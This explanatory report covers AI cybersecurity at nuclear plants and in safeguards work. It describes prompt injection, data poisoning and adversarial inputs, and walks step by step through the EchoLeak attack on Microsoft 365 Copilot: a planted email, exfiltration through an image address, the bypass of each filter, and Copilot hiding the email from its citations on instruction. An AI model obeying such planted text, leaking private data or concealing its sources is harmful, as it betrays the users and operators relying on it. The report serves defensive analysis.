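# Cybersecurity of AI systems in critical infrastructure, and what it means for national security and nuclear safeguards

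## What is being protected, and where AI systems enter

Critical infrastructure is the set of services whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, transport and health care. Operators have run these services with computers for decades and have more recently begun to add artificial intelligence. AI systems now find documents for staff at nuclear power plants, support nuclear inspections, and are used at weapons laboratories and utilities. Their cybersecurity concerns how well they withstand deliberate attack and what an attacker could gain through them. Nuclear sites are prominent in the subject because an attack there could lead to a damaged reactor or missing weapons material, and because their operators put strict barriers between computers long before AI arrived.

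### Two networks and the gap between them

A nuclear plant, like a refinery or a waterworks, has two sets of computers. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, payroll, personnel files and schedules. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a standard American reference from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT to include any programmable system that detects or causes a change in the physical world. This covers door-access systems and building controls as well as industrial machinery.

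Office security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with the data), then availability. In OT, safety comes first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. Operators may not be able to restart a controller in the middle of a physical process the way they could restart a mail server. NIST puts the working life of an office component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Much OT therefore runs on software that its vendor no longer patches. When a patch does exist, engineers must test it thoroughly and plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Some controllers lack the memory for added security software, or have no encryption or password protection.

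Plants separate the two networks in large part to keep equipment that can't be patched quickly away from the internet. They can use firewalls and a buffer zone, or a unidirectional gateway, which lets data flow out of the control network but not back in. The strictest form of separation is an air gap, meaning no connection at all.

A 2019 intrusion at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear power plant, tested such a separation. On 3 September Pukhraj Singh, a cybersecurity analyst who had once worked for India's signals-intelligence agency, passed a third party's tip to the country's National Cyber Coordination Centre. The intrusion became public on 27 October through reports on Twitter. *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant* (Robbins, 2019) reports that the operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, first issued a denial, stating that an attack on the plant's control system "is not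 possible", and then confirmed the intrusion a day later. Its second statement, quoted by Rediff (2019), traced the infection to one user's computer on an internet-connected administrative network that was "isolated from the critical internal network". *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, identified the malware as Dtrack. The Indian broadcaster NDTV describes it as a tool for surveillance and data collection, not for immediate damage.

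The reactors kept running, and no account of the case describes the intruder reaching their controls, so the separation between the office network and the reactor controls seems to have held. How far the intruder got on the office network is less certain. The Department of Atomic Energy, the operator's own parent department, reported a single infected machine. Pukhraj Singh claimed the intruder had "domain controller-level access", which would mean control of the server that manages logins for a whole network. That is hard to reconcile with one infected PC. Even if the official account is right, an intruder on an administrative network can collect names, correspondence and documents that would help with a later, more serious attack.

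Incidents elsewhere do not support the plant's claim after the episode that its critical systems were "air-gapped and impossible to hack". *Lessons from the cyberattack on India's largest nuclear power plant* (Campbell and Singh, 2019) describes air gaps that failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2003 and on classified US military systems in 2008. It counts more than 20 known cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990, including software bugs and badly tested updates as well as deliberate intrusions. It also cites a 2015 report by the British think tank Chatham House, which found employees charging personal phones from USB sockets in reactor control rooms and installing remote-access tools for contractors. Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment, also got into isolated systems. NIST concludes that air gaps alone no longer suffice, because operators keep connecting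 OT to office networks for business data and remote access.

An AI assistant that answers questions about plant documents would most naturally sit on the office side, which the Kudankulam malware reached. Even there, it could cause worse harm than a leak. Among the incidents that an OT system may face, NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators, which can lead them to take the wrong action. An air gap blocks network traffic, but it does not stop a technician from reading a wrong procedure on an office screen and carrying it out on a pump.

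### Safety, security and safeguards

*Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* (Kim, 2024) distinguishes three fields whose names are easily confused. Nuclear safety protects people from accidents. Nuclear security prevents anyone with malicious intent from stealing nuclear material or sabotaging facilities. Nuclear safeguards aim to deter states from secretly building nuclear weapons, or to detect the attempt early. Researchers have tried AI in all three fields, for example to arrange fuel so that no part of a reactor core overheats, to trace seized plutonium to the type of reactor that made it, and to spot uranium containers in photographs.

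Nuclear safety, security and safeguards differ most in what they guard against. Safety engineers deal with physical hazards and human error. Security officers deal with thieves, saboteurs and hackers, and the plant and its government are normally on the same side. Safeguards inspectors guard against cheating by the government itself, which controls the buildings and decides who works in them. A cyberattack is first a matter for nuclear security, but it could also cause an accident, deprive inspectors of information or mislead them.

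The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and regional bodies such as Euratom. A state signs a safeguards agreement and declares its nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes the annual cycle that follows. The agency collects available information about the state and compares it with the declarations, chooses measures suited to that state, plans and carries out inspections, and draws a formal conclusion.

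The core of an inspection is material accounting, which the IAEA likens to the audit of a bank. An inspector compares a facility's books with what the state has reported, then checks that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. Inspectors also check the building against the design the state submitted. They may take environmental samples, since traces of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge". If the seals are intact and the footage is complete, inspectors need not measure everything again. Almost 300 unattended systems help maintain this continuity, and some send data directly to headquarters. Analysts also study commercial satellite images and open sources such as news reports and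 scientific papers.

*IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the latest totals, for 2025, from a video the agency showed in Vienna in November: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, more than 24,000 seals verified, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), written in July by an IAEA safeguards evaluator, gives the number of states as 192. The IAEA's figures for 2023 were 3,136 verifications, 26,000 seals, 1,376 cameras and 1,768 images. In two years, verifications and seals fell slightly and the number of cameras barely changed, while purchases of satellite images rose by more than half. Satellite imagery also looks like the easiest part of the work to automate.

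The IAEA can conclude more about some states than others. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that, for 2024, the agency reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 states. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. It was still evaluating whether 61 of those had anything undeclared, and the other 31 had not brought into force the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Bank-style auditing is worst at finding undeclared activity, so the agency relies more on satellite images and open sources to detect it.

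The agency wants AI to take on some of this work. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told NDTV that it could not hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor started up, and that AI already supports its safeguards work under human oversight. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes an initiative called "SGAi" to find uses for AI in verification and deploy it under rules for responsible use. The document also lists 17 capabilities for which the safeguards department most needs outside support. One is the ability to keep producing safeguards conclusions after a disaster such as a "massive cyber-attack".

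"Safeguards" has two further meanings that cause confusion. In the United States, "Safeguards Information" is a legal class of protected security data about nuclear sites, such as guard forces, alarm layouts, and plans for responding to an assault. It is unclassified, but the law restricts it to people whom the licensee has vetted and who need it for their work. AI companies use "safeguards" for the filters and other controls that stop a model from giving dangerous answers. A plant's chatbot with weak safeguards in the AI companies' sense could therefore leak Safeguards Information without involving IAEA safeguards.

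### Language models and what people attach to them

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment based on the text so far; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any attached documents all reach the model as a single stream of text. Training teaches the model to give some parts of the stream more authority than others, but nothing in the mechanism enforces this, so the model can follow a sentence in an attached document as if it were an instruction. It can also produce a fluent but false answer without any attacker involved. Products such as NIVA, an AI assistant at US nuclear power plants, make such models available to plant staff.

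A general-purpose model has not learned a particular plant's procedures, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies them when a user asks a question. Software first splits the plant's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the text the model processes before answering. This makes answers more specific and lets a reader check them against the original documents. It also lets anyone who can add a document to the library put text in front of the model. Unless the software checks permissions during retrieval, users may also receive passages from files they could not open themselves.

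A model by itself only produces text, but tool access lets some of that text trigger actions. Developers set a format for requests, such as "search this database for that term", and a surrounding program scans the model's output for these requests, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input. The model can act only through this program and the accounts it holds, so the people who install the program decide what the model can do. The same model poses a very different risk with read-only access to a manual library than with an account that can close maintenance orders.

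An AI agent uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal someone gives it. The model chooses a step, the program executes it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step, possibly hundreds of times in one task. Because each choice depends on earlier results, one hostile web page early in the task can affect every later step. Operators can require a person to approve certain steps, but Case Lackner and Zarka (2026) caution in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* that such checks, while essential, may work imperfectly when events move fast.

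Much of the AI in nuclear work consists of image classifiers, which sort photographs and video, and models that monitor sensor readings for signs of a fault or an intrusion. The attacks that matter for these systems differ somewhat from those that matter for language models.

### Four ways to attack an AI system

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in material that a model reads, such as an email or a maintenance record, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker does not need a password, only a way to get the text into that material.

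An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. A camera system might then register a container of uranium as something harmless.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up. The damage may stay hidden until a particular question or image triggers it, long after the attacker has gone.

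In a supply-chain compromise, the operator buys or downloads something malicious or altered, such as a model file, a software library, a vendor's update or a sensor. The operator then installs it with whatever permissions the genuine product would have had.

These categories overlap. A doctored manual in a RAG library is poisoned data, and it is also a prompt injection if the doctored passage contains an instruction to the model. Case Lackner and Zarka, whose report came out of a workshop with 20 technical experts and regulators, single out data poisoning and adversarial inputs as new attacks that AI brings into nuclear facilities. They add that because the reasoning of AI systems can be opaque, it is hard to verify that a system is working as intended. It is presumably also hard to notice when it stops doing so.

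### Cybersecurity readiness as four questions

Whether an AI system is ready for use in such a place depends on what it can read, what it can change, who can feed it input, and what happens if it is wrong or hijacked.

What an AI system can read limits what it can leak. An assistant on an office network can often read everything in the search index, which may be much more than any one employee could open. Engineers first ask what the system can change or control. A reassuring answer, such as that the system is read-only or has no link to the controls, can end the discussion too early, because people act on its output.

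The third question is easy to underrate. A plant may let only vetted staff use its AI assistant but still fill the assistant's library with vendor manuals, contractor reports and emails from anyone. The problem is harder in nuclear safeguards, because the inspected state controls the scene in front of the camera. The party with the strongest motive to deceive an image classifier therefore also supplies its images.

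The fourth question covers both error and attack because a procedure invented by a model and one planted by an intruder can have the same physical effect on a plant. Errors occur more or less at random, so a plant can estimate their rate by testing, whereas an attacker picks the moment and the question at which a wrong answer does most harm. A good average score in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence about attack. Case Lackner and Zarka consider it unrealistic to prevent every attack on a highly digital plant. They would have designers remove the opportunities for digital systems to affect fundamental safety functions, and make sure that a facility can return quickly to safe operation after an incident. On that view, a plant can tolerate some uncertainty about the third question, who can reach a system, if the system's failure would do little harm. A system whose failure could be grave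 needs much stronger evidence about who can reach it. Regulators developed their existing cyber rules for plants around conventional computers, for which "who can feed it input" mostly meant who could log in or plug something in.

### AI as the target and AI as the attacker's tool

All four questions concern AI as a target. Attackers also use AI, and this calls for different defences. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change Information and Computer Security*, Hewes described both problems for the IAEA in June 2023. Attackers could use AI to write better malware and automate attacks, and they could manipulate a facility's own AI into giving false readings. Case Lackner and Zarka treat attackers' use of AI as a separate category of risk because it does not depend on what is installed at a plant. They argue that commercial and open-source models help even fairly unskilled adversaries analyse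 data about a facility, write convincing fraudulent messages to its staff and generate malware.

A plant that bans AI still faces this second problem. It cannot control what the attacker's model can read or change, so it can only assume that competent attacks will become cheaper and more frequent, and strengthen its ordinary defences to match. A plant that installs AI faces both problems, and they can combine, as when an attacker uses one model to write a document that misleads the plant's own.

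## AI assistants at US nuclear power plants

Staff at Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, spend an estimated 15,000 hours a year searching through databases, records and procedures. The figure comes from Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), quoted in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). US nuclear plants adopted language models to shorten this work, and in under two years their use spread from Diablo Canyon to most of the country's reactors.

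### From one plant to most of the fleet

PG&E announced its system in November 2024. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) describes it as the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The software, Neutron Enterprise, comes from Atomic Canyon, a start-up in nearby San Luis Obispo. Atomic Canyon downloaded about 53 million pages of public records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants. It then used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train a family of models, FERMI, on the industry's vocabulary. PG&E runs the software inside the plant on eight Nvidia H100 processors, without cloud access.

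The first users could search only public NRC records. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025, along with RAG and text recognition for scanned pages. Outside oversight was informal. Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC voluntarily, and the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body, learned of the deal from the press. After a representative took part in two fact-finding visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, the committee reported no safety concerns, but the system still held only public documents at that point.

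Three industry bodies then ran a competition in 2025 for a shared national assistant and chose Atomic Canyon to build it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. The three bodies were the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which operators share lessons from incidents; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The assistant is called the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants. Atomic Canyon opened NIVA to the whole US fleet in August 2026.

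Its main competitor, Nuclearn, sells software that drafts procedures, searches licensing archives and sorts reports of problems. Nuclearn's founders, Brad Fox and Jerrold Vincent, used to work in nuclear operations.

By October 2026, nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). ScottMadden, a consultancy, has tracked more than 60 deployments across the fleet, and roughly 60% of them are in active use but have no measured operating benefit (*AI in Nuclear Operations*). IEEE Spectrum reports that Nuclearn has more than 65 US partners, whereas Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* gives more than 65 reactors worldwide. Some operators also build their own tools. Southern Nuclear employees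 have created agents with Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot, and Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) reports thousands of documented uses, some of them in maintenance.

IEEE Spectrum adds that the NIVA and Nuclearn models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". It seems right that the models don't control the plants, since no public description of either product connects it to reactor equipment. But they may still influence operations, because the people who maintain the equipment ask them questions.

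### NIVA's design

The fullest public account of NIVA's structure is *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides that EPRI's Robert Austin showed at an NRC symposium in March 2026. Austin calls the platform "federated", meaning that the partner organisations keep their own data and infrastructure, and no single body holds everything. During the pilot, users needed an INPO login and special permission.

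NIVA has three functions. The Nuclear Energy Institute leads the knowledge assistant, which answers plain-language questions using NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI reports. INPO leads the operating-experience search, which finds past events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. EPRI leads the troubleshooting function, which is intended to draft plans for dealing with degraded components. The first two are in use. Atomic Canyon was still developing the third at the August launch and aimed to pilot it by the end of the year.

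The legend of Austin's architecture diagram lists RAG, ordinary programming interfaces and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. Each data owner runs a small program, called a server, that offers functions such as "search this archive" and describes each one in a few lines of text. The assistant's software adds those descriptions to the model's input and sends the model's requests to the right server.

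MCP would suit a federated system well. EPRI, for example, could let NIVA search its archive without handing the archive over. But MCP only standardises the exchange and cannot verify that a returned document is genuine. The model also processes the tool descriptions and results as text, so an intruder who took over one partner's server could write directly into the assistant's input. Austin's slides mention MCP but don't specify which connections use it.

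It is also unclear which model writes the answers. FERMI, which Atomic Canyon presents as the nuclear expertise in the product, is a retrieval engine that only finds the passages, and Nuclear Engineering International's list of NIVA's components does not include a model that writes answers. The choice of model matters for security because its training largely determines how readily it obeys an instruction hidden in a document.

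### One question, from login to work order

Suppose an engineer has a cooling pump with overheating bearings and wants to know how other plants dealt with the same fault.

The engineer's login is the first place an outsider could enter. Someone who had the engineer's INPO password and could pass whatever second check the system requires could log in to NIVA as the engineer.

The user's question comes next, perhaps with attachments. TroubleBot, a separate EPRI chatbot, accepts drawings, manufacturers' manuals and design documents. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) describes it as open to EPRI members in a test version. If NIVA's troubleshooting function works the same way, a file that a contractor emailed that morning could enter the model's input without passing through a librarian.

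FERMI then searches for matching passages. A planted passage could reach the results through a partner's server, a vendor's manual or an incident report from another plant. Atomic Canyon has published FERMI as open source, which lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. But if NIVA uses something close to the published version, an attacker could also use that version to adjust a passage in private until it ranked highly for questions about pumps.

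The model that writes the answer receives the question and the passages together, so an instruction planted in a passage could take effect. This happened in EchoLeak, where an email made an office assistant leak data. A hijacked model might leave out a warning or change a number. If it can call search functions through MCP, it might also collect documents the engineer never asked about.

NIVA returns an answer with citations. The engineer may open the cited pages, decide what to do and write a work order. That work order may contain a sentence that NIVA took from an outside document, but the technician who reads the sentence sees no citation and has no reason to suspect a machine wrote it. If the plant later indexes the work order, NIVA can use the sentence as a source for future answers.

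### What the assistants can read

Axios describes NIVA as combining FERMI with proprietary industry information, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. Neutron, the version used inside a plant, connects to that plant's licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. At Diablo Canyon, these documents total more than two billion pages, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

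Most of these pages would be of little use to an attacker on their own, but together they could show which component keeps failing at which plant, how long it takes to replace and who does the work. An intruder on an ordinary office network, like the one at Kudankulam, has to open files one at a time to find this information, whereas an intruder with a stolen login to an AI assistant could ask for it. Zawalick's 15,000 hours measure the labour the assistant saves staff, and it would save an intruder the same kind of labour.

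How bad this would be depends on whether the software limits each user to documents that person could already open, and whether anyone notices strange questions from an account. Fox says in Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear* that everything in Nuclearn is "permission-based and auditable" and that each customer's environment is isolated from the others. With a shared service like NIVA, one utility's carelessness with passwords could expose material from the whole industry, a risk that no plant can manage alone.

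### What they can change

The two NIVA assistants now in use are for search and conversation. Neither has a published function for writing to a plant's records, so NIVA is among the safer systems in this respect.

Nuclearn's products go further by ranking reports of problems at the plant. Every US plant has a corrective action programme, in which staff report anything wrong, from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, and reviewers decide how serious it is. Vincent told Latitude Media that a team of people used to do this job and that "we can do it automatically". Elsewhere Vincent stresses that users verify the output and remain in control. If both statements are true, the protection depends on how many of the automatic decisions a person actually checks. The investment-research firm Sacra says the products also connect to software that plants use to manage maintenance, such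 as Maximo and SAP. Software that ranks problem reports can influence whether a faulty valve is repaired this month or next year, although it cannot operate the valve itself.

Another Nuclearn agent helps staff decide whether they must report an event to the NRC under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.72, according to the nuclear cybersecurity company InfraShield. The rule gives plants only hours to report some events. If the agent wrongly indicated that a report wasn't required and nobody caught the error, the NRC would remain uninformed while the event was still going on.

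### Who can feed them input

Starting with public records, as PG&E did, protects confidentiality because the system then holds no secrets to leak. But outsiders can add to public records more easily than to other records. The NRC's database holds letters and comments from members of the public as well as the agency's own guides, so an assistant that indexed all of it would contain text from people whom no plant has vetted.

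As long as the library holds only public documents, a malicious instruction hidden in such a letter could do little worse than spoil an answer. The danger grows when the plant adds its internal documents, because the same system then holds both text written by outsiders and material worth stealing. NIVA's knowledge assistant draws on a narrower set of official guides and industry reports, which should make it harder to insert malicious instructions. Its operating-experience search relies on reports from many organisations, so a plant has to trust the staff and computers of all of them. Nuclearn's corrective-action product could be attacked in another way, because it needs training on each customer's data. Someone who could tamper with a plant's past reports might train it to rate a certain kind of fault as minor.

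### When the advice is wrong

Lauderdale argues that document search carries little risk because workers can go back to the old way of searching if the software fails to find something. That fallback is less useful when the software gives a confident wrong answer, because the worker doesn't know to use it. The Markup notes that Neutron's summaries could contain errors, though the underlying documents would stay unchanged.

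The planned troubleshooting assistant would carry greater risks. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it would guide operators step by step through mechanical problems and suggest which equipment might have failed. A wrong suggestion could lead a crew to work on a healthy pump while the faulty one keeps running, or an engineer to accept a temperature that should have prompted a shutdown. Plants have independent reviews and backup equipment to guard against such mistakes, so a single bad answer would be unlikely to cause an accident. An attacker would be more likely to cause harm with a small error that many engineers repeat, and a shared assistant could give the same bad advice at dozens of plants.

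The vendors' main defence is citation. NIVA's answers link to their sources, and engineers are supposed to check troubleshooting advice against the original paper records before acting on it. Texas A&M University's RADIANT-LLM also gives a document name and page number, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). Citations help readers catch invented answers, because the cited page will not support them, but they help much less against a doctored document, because the doctored page will match the answer. Checking the paper original is a safeguard, since an intruder who alters a digital file does not alter the paper copy. But fetching it takes back some of the time the assistant was meant to save, and staff may well stop doing so after a few hundred correct answers.

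### What anyone has tested

Retrieval gives a model source documents to work from, but the model can still misread a passage or combine two that do not belong together, and the search can return an outdated revision. Vincent's claim that Nuclearn's AI "doesn't hallucinate because it's grounded in context" is therefore too strong. Czeszumska reports that in EPRI's initial tests of a separate prototype for questions about dismantling plants, 80% of answers were correct or partly correct. The other 20% were neither, even though the prototype's design includes both retrieval and a check for hallucinations.

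Few published figures support the assurances about commercial products. Nuclear Engineering International says field testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no figures for the number of questions or mistakes. Austin marked the screenshots of NIVA in the March slides "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". In September 2025, Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory announced plans for a common benchmark of nuclear language models, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. A benchmark would allow fair comparisons of accuracy, but it would be of little use for judging resistance to attack unless the test material included hostile documents.

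Less public information is available about security. Distill Intelligence's *Nuclearn holds ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification* reports that Nuclearn meets a widely used international standard for managing information security. Auditors check whether a company identifies its risks and runs suitable controls. The certificate does not show how the product behaves when someone plants an instruction in a maintenance record. Neither Atomic Canyon nor Nuclearn appears to have published results from any attack on its product, whether by its own staff or by outsiders. They may have run such tests privately, and there are reasons not to publish the details of a weakness in software that nuclear plants use. A plant considering a purchase can ask for the results under a confidentiality agreement, but the public cannot.

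Part of NIVA's six-month pilot may have run before its security work was finished. The pilot ended in August, so it must have started around February. Austin's slides scheduled "Security Implementation" and the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026, when the other two functions were already complete. Two weeks later, Czeszumska put both items in the first quarter. The troubleshooting module then slipped to late 2026. The launch coverage does not report what the security work consisted of or whether it slipped too.

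### On site or in the cloud

Diablo Canyon's system runs on the plant's own hardware, but the software does not require this. Atomic Canyon's *AI-powered innovation* lists on-premises, cloud and hybrid options for Neutron. Nuclearn sells both an on-site system and one that it hosts. NIVA's portal is a shared service with a common login, and neither Austin nor the launch coverage makes clear where its writing model runs.

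Running the system on site removes the cloud provider as a target and keeps questions and documents from crossing the internet. If the plant also blocks outgoing connections from the server, a hijacked model can't easily send data out. "No cloud access" is still weaker than an air gap, because employees presumably reach the assistant from office computers, and an intruder who controls one of those can read whatever its user can. An on-site system also needs people to maintain it. A cloud provider can correct a flaw for every customer in a day, but a plant has to obtain, check and install each update, and may run a vulnerable version in the meantime.

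Specialists monitor a hosted system and patch it quickly, but the plant must trust the provider's staff, and a single breach could affect many customers. Hosting also raises export control issues because US rules restrict sharing nuclear technology with foreign nationals. Keeping the system on site seems the better choice for a plant's procedures and maintenance history, but the case for it is weaker for published NRC guides, which anyone can download.

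### A private model on one GPU

Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme form of isolation in *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*. They trained a language model from scratch on a single graphics processor (GPU) to show that a nuclear organisation could own the whole process, from the training text to the finished model, without sending anything to an outside company. The researchers worked at Dalhousie University and Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility that also sits on NIVA's oversight committee.

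The model's data came from one book, *Essential CANDU*, a free textbook on Canada's reactor design. About 80% of the text was used for training and the rest for checking progress. The model has 12 layers, represents each word fragment as 768 numbers, and can process 256 fragments at a time, which is fewer than 200 English words. It learned in the usual way, by predicting the next fragment, and went through the training text 20 times on a laptop.

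The team then had the model complete sentences about reactors. It produced nuclear terms such as "decay reactions" and the name of Ontario's Darlington plant, but its text often lost coherence after a few fragments. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the model's small size and single source of training text. They propose next taking an existing small model, such as GPT-2, and training it further on nuclear texts. They report no security test, and one would have meant little because the model could not follow instructions from anyone, including an attacker.

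Isolation keeps the questions from outside providers and the documents off the internet, and training from scratch avoids the risk of downloading a model that someone has tampered with. The model still depends on outsiders for its programming libraries and probably for its vocabulary, which has 50,257 word fragments, the same number as GPT-2's. Isolation also does not protect against an employee who misuses access or a false statement in the training text.

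Training a model on a plant's own documents might let users extract text from files they aren't allowed to open, because the model blends all the documents into one set of numbers and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. RAG avoids this problem because the retrieval system can check whether a user may see each passage. The plant would also have to retrain the model whenever it revised a procedure, and the model could not cite the page an answer came from. A plant that wants privacy would do better to run a capable existing model on its own hardware and keep the documents in a separate searchable library, roughly as Diablo Canyon has done. It would still have to decide which documents and updates to let in, and who checks them first.

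## EchoLeak, an email that made an office AI assistant leak data

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found that they could steal a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to open the email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, could retrieve the email while answering an ordinary question and follow the instructions inside. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Copilot is an office product, but it uses RAG, as NIVA does, and staff at Southern Nuclear already build their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot.

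### From the inbox to an outside server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the material that employee can open, including their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't log in to Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the email joins the material Copilot searches.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim's researchers exploited this. They wrote a long email that touched on many everyday office subjects, so that some passage would resemble whatever the employee asked about. Each passage included the same instruction to put the most sensitive information available into a web address on the attacker's server. Once Copilot had retrieved a passage, the model applied the instruction to everything else in its input, such as the chat history and the internal files fetched for the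 question.

The data still had to leave the company, and Copilot could not send emails on its own. The researchers therefore had the model include an image in its answer, with the stolen text in the image's address. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer sent the text out without anyone clicking on anything.

EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, but it still depended on the victim using Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, whereas in Ravia's more technical account the employee has to ask a question that brings the email up. Ravia knew of no user behaviour or administrator setting that would have prevented the attack for people who used Copilot.

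Microsoft had put a defence at each step, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier, a model that screens incoming text for injected instructions, missed the email because the researchers had worded it as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but overlooked links in a less common format. The page loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those, a Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request. The email also asked the reader never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed this instruction and left it out of the answer's references. This matters for nuclear assistants because their vendors rely on citations as the main defence against wrong answers.

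### The repair, and whether anyone used the flaw

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found related problems in May and completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft took a very long time for such a repair, partly because the problem was so new that involving the right teams took a while. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, and that Microsoft has reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations.

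No one has found evidence of a real attack. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and the copy of its advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists "No" under exploitation. This assurance comes from the company that ran the service and held its records, and a victim would have noticed at most a broken image. The assurance is still plausible because Aim kept the method private until the fix was complete.

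EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system. In a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he had already seen similar thefts demonstrated in a dozen products, but those relied on the user clicking a link. Aim's advance was to remove the click from an attack on a very widely used product. Microsoft has since disclosed another flaw that exposed information through the same assistant (Microsoft Security Response Center, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*).

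### Why the model followed the email

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction arrives in material the model retrieves. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction. In the record it supplied to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft classed EchoLeak with older injection flaws, a family that includes SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form entry to the database separately, so that the database never executes the entry.

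A language model has no second channel of this kind, since it receives the rules, question and email as one stream of text. Developers can mark outside text as untrusted with labels around it, but attackers can forge the labels because they are also text. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

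Deleting everything that looks like a command wouldn't help either. Ordinary office email is full of requests, and Ravia argues that this makes a message like Aim's inherently hard to detect. The problem is presumably worse at a nuclear plant, where procedures consist almost entirely of commands. A filter strict enough to catch every planted instruction might also remove the step that tells a technician to close a valve.

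### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison calls the conditions behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, processes text from unvetted people, and can send data out. Each is common and useful. An assistant that reads only public web pages can be hijacked but has no secrets to leak. One that reads only vetted internal files gives an outsider no obvious place to plant an instruction. A hijacked assistant that cannot send data out can collect confidential material but cannot deliver it to the attacker.

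It is hard to know which conditions hold. Copilot's designers had not given it a tool for sending data to outsiders, but an image in an answer sent data out anyway. A plant that blocks all outgoing connections from both the assistant's server and the screens that display its answers removes far more of these unintended routes than one that only switches off the email function.

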